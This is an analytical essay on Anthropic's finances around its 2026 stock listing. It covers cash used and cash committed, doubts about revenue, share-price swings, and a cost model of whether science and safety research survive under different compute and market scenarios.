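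Klement's worry about compute costs is more convincing, because Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell in the third quarter. A price war would reduce that ratio further. If token prices had been 30 per cent lower that quarter and customers had used no more tokens, Anthropic would have lost about $5.7 billion instead of $0.6 billion. Customers usually use more tokens when prices fall, but serving the extra tokens takes more chips.

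Jared Bernstein and his co-author also argue that AI is in a financial bubble. By several analysts' estimates, the companies building data centres need an extra $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion a year in AI revenue by 2030, five or six times what they make now. The co-author expects "trillions of dollars of profits" eventually, but too late to justify the spending. It is too early to test this forecast, which concerns the owners of data centres more than the laboratories that rent from them. If the owners have built too much, chips will become cheaper to rent, which would help research. But Amazon and Google would have less money to invest in laboratories, and Anthropic would still owe what it has already promised.

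### Cash used and cash promised

SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip and AI industries, drew a much more favorable conclusion from Anthropic's prospectus. It subtracted the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June from the total the company had raised, and found that Anthropic had used up only $9.4 billion. The firm called this probably the most efficient scaling of a business in the history of capitalism. Mowshowitz quotes the passage and also considers Anthropic profitable. He has no obvious reason to flatter the company, since he thinks it might contribute to human extinction.

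The $9.4 billion figure for cash used is correct, but it understates the cost of growth. Anthropic's accumulated losses are $132.9 billion, of which $113.2 billion reflects the rising value of its convertible notes and similar instruments. The remaining $19.7 billion is about twice the cash used. Part of the difference is pay in shares, which dilutes existing shareholders' stakes but uses no cash.

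Past spending is also a poor guide to what Anthropic has promised to spend. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the 12 months after September, according to AktienCheck's *Anthropic Aktie*. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year and other costs stayed at about $22 billion, excluding the charge for matching employees' donations, the company would fall short by about $25 billion. It would have roughly $237 billion to draw on, including money from the listing and the private placement. Once suppliers had delivered everything in the five largest deals, at an average of $103 billion a year, the shortfall would be about $58 billion a year and the money would last about four years.

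This rough calculation agrees with Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026), which estimated that the company had a few years before it would have to borrow at the high rates charged to companies rated below investment grade. So Anthropic could survive disappointing results for a long time, though probably not indefinitely.

### Doubts about revenue

Ed Zitron, who sells a newsletter highly critical of the AI industry, questioned the laboratories' revenue figures in *AI Is A Money Trap* (August 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic were leaking "annualised" revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Zitron estimated that Anthropic had actually earned about $1.5 billion that year up to July.

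It was a good estimate. Anthropic's prospectus later showed revenue of $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025, and July at the leaked pace would add between $0.33 billion and $0.42 billion. The leaked figures were about right too, since monthly revenue rising steadily from $72 million in January to $333 million at the start of July would total about $1.2 billion over those six months.

Zitron's forecasts did worse. He expected new usage limits to drive away many subscribers, and he called the coding tool Cursor the weak point of the whole bubble. Cursor's maker was then Anthropic's largest customer, and two customers supplied $1.4 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion in annualised revenue, or 28 per cent. The loss of any one customer would now matter much less. In the first nine months of 2026, five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue. Over the year to September, the number of customers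 spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900, and existing customers' spending grew roughly ninefold, according to Financial Express.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, sees no "chance in hell" that Anthropic will meet its projections. Mowshowitz replied that he would bet against anyone who offered odds to match that certainty. PYMNTS gives a revenue target of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. To reach that, Anthropic would have to grow by about 15 per cent a quarter from its third-quarter level. It grew by 47 per cent in that quarter, down from 144 per cent in the one before. The company will easily beat the target if growth slows gently from here, but will fall far short if the growth rate keeps dropping by two-thirds every quarter, as it just did.

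PYMNTS reports that some investors have cut their year-end forecasts for Anthropic to about $74 billion. This is presumably an annual pace, because Anthropic would need $41 billion in the fourth quarter to earn that much in the calendar year. The forecast is only 9 per cent above the third-quarter pace, so if these investors are right, Marcus's argument has some merit. Mowshowitz expects an impressive fourth quarter because he thinks Anthropic's newest models are the best available.

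A more cynical argument is that the companies went public because insiders wanted to sell before a bubble burst. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Is Running Out of Time*, attributes this view to Michael Hartnett of Bank of America. He does not share it, though he thinks the companies were short of time. So far the facts don't fit Hartnett's view well. OpenAI postponed its listing, and existing holders supplied only about 2 per cent of the shares in Anthropic's offering. But more of Anthropic's insiders can sell from 15 December, when the lock-up releases up to 303 million shares, according to a later *Anthropic Aktie* article on the same site. Heavy selling by founders and early investors once they are allowed to sell would be better evidence for Hartnett's view than anything that happened in November.

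### What the share price shows

Anthropic's share price has moved too much, on too little news, to settle these arguments. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that the shares closed their first day above the offer price even though US indexes were at seven-month lows. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reported that they touched $73.85 six days after the debut, below the $83 offer price. On 3 December they closed at $121.04. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026) attributed the rally largely to speculation, since the company had yet to report quarterly results as a listed company.

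AktienCheck blamed the earlier fall mostly on a slump in technology shares. Analysts also disagree on what the stock is worth. Their estimates in late November ranged from $59 to $155, and two analysts at the same firm, Hedgeye, valued it at $59 and $92.

Anthropic's share price could still show whether investors punish caution. In June, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* raised the possibility of angry earnings calls after a competitor released a better model, but also suggested that investors might pay more for shares in a company they considered safe. An early test came on 30 November, when Anthropic announced the delay to its next top model. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

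The evidence doesn't show that the delay caused the rise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. The company hadn't confirmed them and some experts were dismissive, but investors may have bought shares because of them. AI shares had also begun to recover on the previous trading day, when Anthropic's rose 11 per cent before the delay was announced. At most, the rise shows that a six-week delay didn't worry investors enough to outweigh the other influences on the share price. They may react differently if a quarterly report shows that a delay has reduced the company's sales. The next report is due around 24 February 2027.

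### Whether a successful company would keep the research

Forrester, a firm that advises businesses on technology, expected the listing to change Anthropic's priorities. In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* (June 2026), it predicted higher prices, a run of acquisitions, and a coding product that Anthropic would develop more for cost efficiency than for new abilities. Forrester has an interest in this forecast because it sells advice on controlling AI costs and ended the article by offering a session.

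There was little sign of the shift before the listing. Anthropic's compute costs rose by 77 per cent in the third quarter, and METR found that the company's development of new models was speeding up. But Forrester's prediction was mainly about the period after the listing, and two weeks of trading is too short a time to test it.

Investors could push Anthropic to spend less on research by comparing it with older companies. SAN noted that Google spends up to 15 per cent of its revenue on research and development. Anthropic spent about 60 per cent in the first half of 2026, when its research spending ran at about $19.4 billion a year. From that level, it could reach Google's ratio by cutting research roughly in half at today's revenue, or by keeping research spending the same and nearly doubling today's revenue. As long as sales grow quickly, shareholders can get the ratio they want without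 pressing for research cuts.

The sociologist Mark Carrigan had also assumed that a stock market listing forces financial discipline on a company, until SpaceX made him doubt it. Companies used to have to wait about a year and show consistent profits before joining the main stock indexes. Some index providers changed their rules to admit SpaceX almost immediately, despite its losses. Funds that track an index must buy whatever is in it, so billions of dollars went into SpaceX's shares regardless of how anyone judged its spending. In *Does the SpaceX IPO suggest AI labs won’t be fiscally disciplined*, Carrigan admitted he was out of his depth but asked whether AI laboratories would get the same treatment.

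He may be partly right. According to AktienCheck, Bloomberg has reported that Anthropic could join the Nasdaq 100 index on 21 December. Index funds won't sell because of one bad quarter, but other investors will, and they move the price. SpaceX's shares fell sharply after their early jump, despite the index funds. Steadier shareholders also protect whatever managers want to do, whether that is pure mathematics or something much less useful.

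### A new Bell Labs

Some writers hope the research will do more than survive. *The Next Bell Labs*, an essay by someone who has never worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, proposes that laboratories use their money and chips to support research, as AT&T did with its telephone revenue. Each company would set aside a research budget, and its charter would reserve 15 per cent of that budget's chip time for exploratory work. Teams would receive compute credits every quarter, so everyone could see what each project used.

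If the budget covered all the compute Anthropic used for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026, exploratory research would have received about $890 million, more than twice the estimate for safety research. If it covered a tenth of that compute, exploratory research would have received $89 million, still enough to pay for several mathematics programmes.

Reserving chip time is a good idea, because a budget in dollars doesn't help a team that can't get chips. But the essay also explains that the plan could fail, since investors may see the work as waste and new managers may shrink it. Parent companies funded older laboratories from their revenue, while AI companies depended on investors. Anthropic has since come close to paying for its research from sales, so dependence on investors is now a smaller obstacle. The lack of a monopoly is a bigger one, because even if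 a charter reserves chips, the people who wrote it can usually change it when a competitor gets ahead.

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, is more pessimistic about companies and more hopeful about governments. In *Emerging Technology*, it blames the end of the great company laboratories on the rise of profit as the main corporate goal, which it considers incompatible with basic research. (AT&T had plenty of shareholders who wanted profits, so regulation must have mattered too.) It proposes that federal agencies fund basic research inside companies as well as at universities. A programme with its own outside funding would be much safer from shareholders, though a government can withdraw funding as easily as a company can.

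Private money is also going to science outside the big laboratories. Quartz listed several new ventures that invoke Bell Labs. One of them, Periodic Labs, raised more than $300 million and hired over 20 researchers from OpenAI, Meta and Google to build AI that runs physical experiments. Another, Episteme, is backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank. These ventures could hire researchers whose programmes had closed, but most of the ventures will eventually need something to sell.

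### Research that outlives its funder

*Math after AI* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that the ways of paying mathematicians have changed over the years and can change again, and that teaching will remain one of their main jobs. It also rejects the idea of an academic field that does without AI. On this view, the end of a company's mathematics programme would be only a setback for mathematics.

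*Frontier models, transparency and trust* takes a less relaxed view, predicting that nearly all the coming discoveries will pass through private laboratories because few outsiders can use the best models or pay for enough compute. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who said the laboratories may already supply a fairly high share of the money spent on proofs, since there aren't many working mathematicians and most of them have to teach.

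Outsiders could take over some kinds of work more easily than others. A university department could afford to produce the average result that OpenAI published in October, once a similar model was on sale, but no department could easily run 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes for days. If the companies lost interest, outsiders could continue much of the cheaper work with a delay of some months, but the largest attempts would probably stop.

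The security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author suggested in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that, if the companies collapsed, they should become university research centres or, preferably, public agencies that provide AI as a public good. Given Anthropic's recent results, few people expect a collapse soon. But under the proposal, a company's research could continue after its collapse, provided that somebody else paid for the chips.

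### Three scenarios

The funding condition introduced earlier lets us compare projects under different conditions. Suppose a laboratory has three projects. The numbers are invented, but the science programme is the earlier mathematics example, and the safety team's chips cost about as much as a year of spending at the rate in Anthropic's sample week.

| $ million a year | Staff | Chips at contract price | Benefit to the company |
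|---|---|---|---|
| Small science programme | 20 | 40 | 70 |
| Large safety team | 300 | 700 | 1,500 |
| Costly training run | 200 | 3,000 | 12,000 |

The real cost of a project is

cost = staff + m × chips

where m is what the chips could earn elsewhere, divided by what the laboratory pays for them. If customers would pay exactly the contract price for the same chip time, m is 1. If they are queuing for it, m is higher.

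| Scenario | m | Science programme | Safety team | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong growth, enough chips | 1 | Keep (70 against 60) | Keep (1,500 against 1,000) | Keep (12,000 against 3,200) |
| Share price falls, sales hold up | 1 | Cut (50 against 60) | Keep (1,300 against 1,000) | Keep (12,000 against 3,200) |
| Share price and sales both fall | 0.25 | Keep (50 against 30) | Keep (1,300 against 475) | Keep (6,000 against 950) |
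| Shortage of compute | 3 | Cut (70 against 140) | Cut (1,500 against 2,400) | Keep (12,000 against 9,200) |

If growth is strong and chips arrive on time, Anthropic doesn't have to cut anything. The science programme costs less than a thousandth of the company's current annual revenue, and hardly any shareholder would notice it. The safety team would probably grow, though perhaps more slowly than the company.

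The second scenario assumes that investors turn against anything that looks like a luxury, which takes $20 million off the science programme's benefit and $200 million off the safety team's. If sales hold up, the chips are still valuable and the science programme fails the test. If sales fall too, the programme survives, because the laboratory has few customers for chips it must pay for anyway, which makes science cheap. Once the cash ran out, though, the company would cut salaries, and a science team with no product would be an obvious place to start. The company would keep the training run whether or not sales fell, perhaps making it smaller, because without new models it would lose its customers.

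In a shortage, the laboratory drops the cheapest project and keeps the most expensive one. The science programme fails once m passes 1.25, the safety team at about 1.7 and the training run only at about 3.9. An m of 3 is plausible, since a laboratory with gross margins like Anthropic's can sell chip time for several times what it costs.

The test counts only the company's own interest, and managers can ignore it. According to Nolan, at the end of November Anthropic was moving more than 100 people to safety work despite being short of compute, and had already moved dozens. OpenAI, by most accounts, did the reverse with its Superalignment team. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts the company. A laboratory can also shrink a safety team more easily than close it, and would first take chips from long-range research while keeping the work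 that customers and regulators ask about.

A small programme can lose its chips for reasons unrelated to its budget. A training run may need thousands of chips at once, so a manager who is 200 short will look for a project that can spare them. Projects with no customers and no senior defender are the easiest to take from. Dubach's *Do Not Disturb My Circles* reports that AlphaFold 2 trained on 128 of Google's chips for 11 days, at an estimated cost of under $1 million. Hassabis wanted to do more work like it and said commercial pressure got in the way. The competition took his researchers' time and his own attention, since a shortage of 128 chips can't have been the reason.

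Small programmes have one advantage in a shortage because their work can wait. A laboratory can run single-agent proof attempts at night or between larger jobs, when the chips would otherwise earn little, so m for those hours may be close to zero. That would sustain the kind of mathematics OpenAI published in October, but not another project like the Navier–Stokes one.

Of the three scenarios, the shortage was closest to Anthropic's situation in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic spent $5 billion in one quarter renting chips at short notice, which it is unlikely to have done if it had chips to spare. How long the shortage lasts depends largely on when suppliers deliver the capacity Anthropic has already ordered, and on whether customers have found uses for all of it by then.
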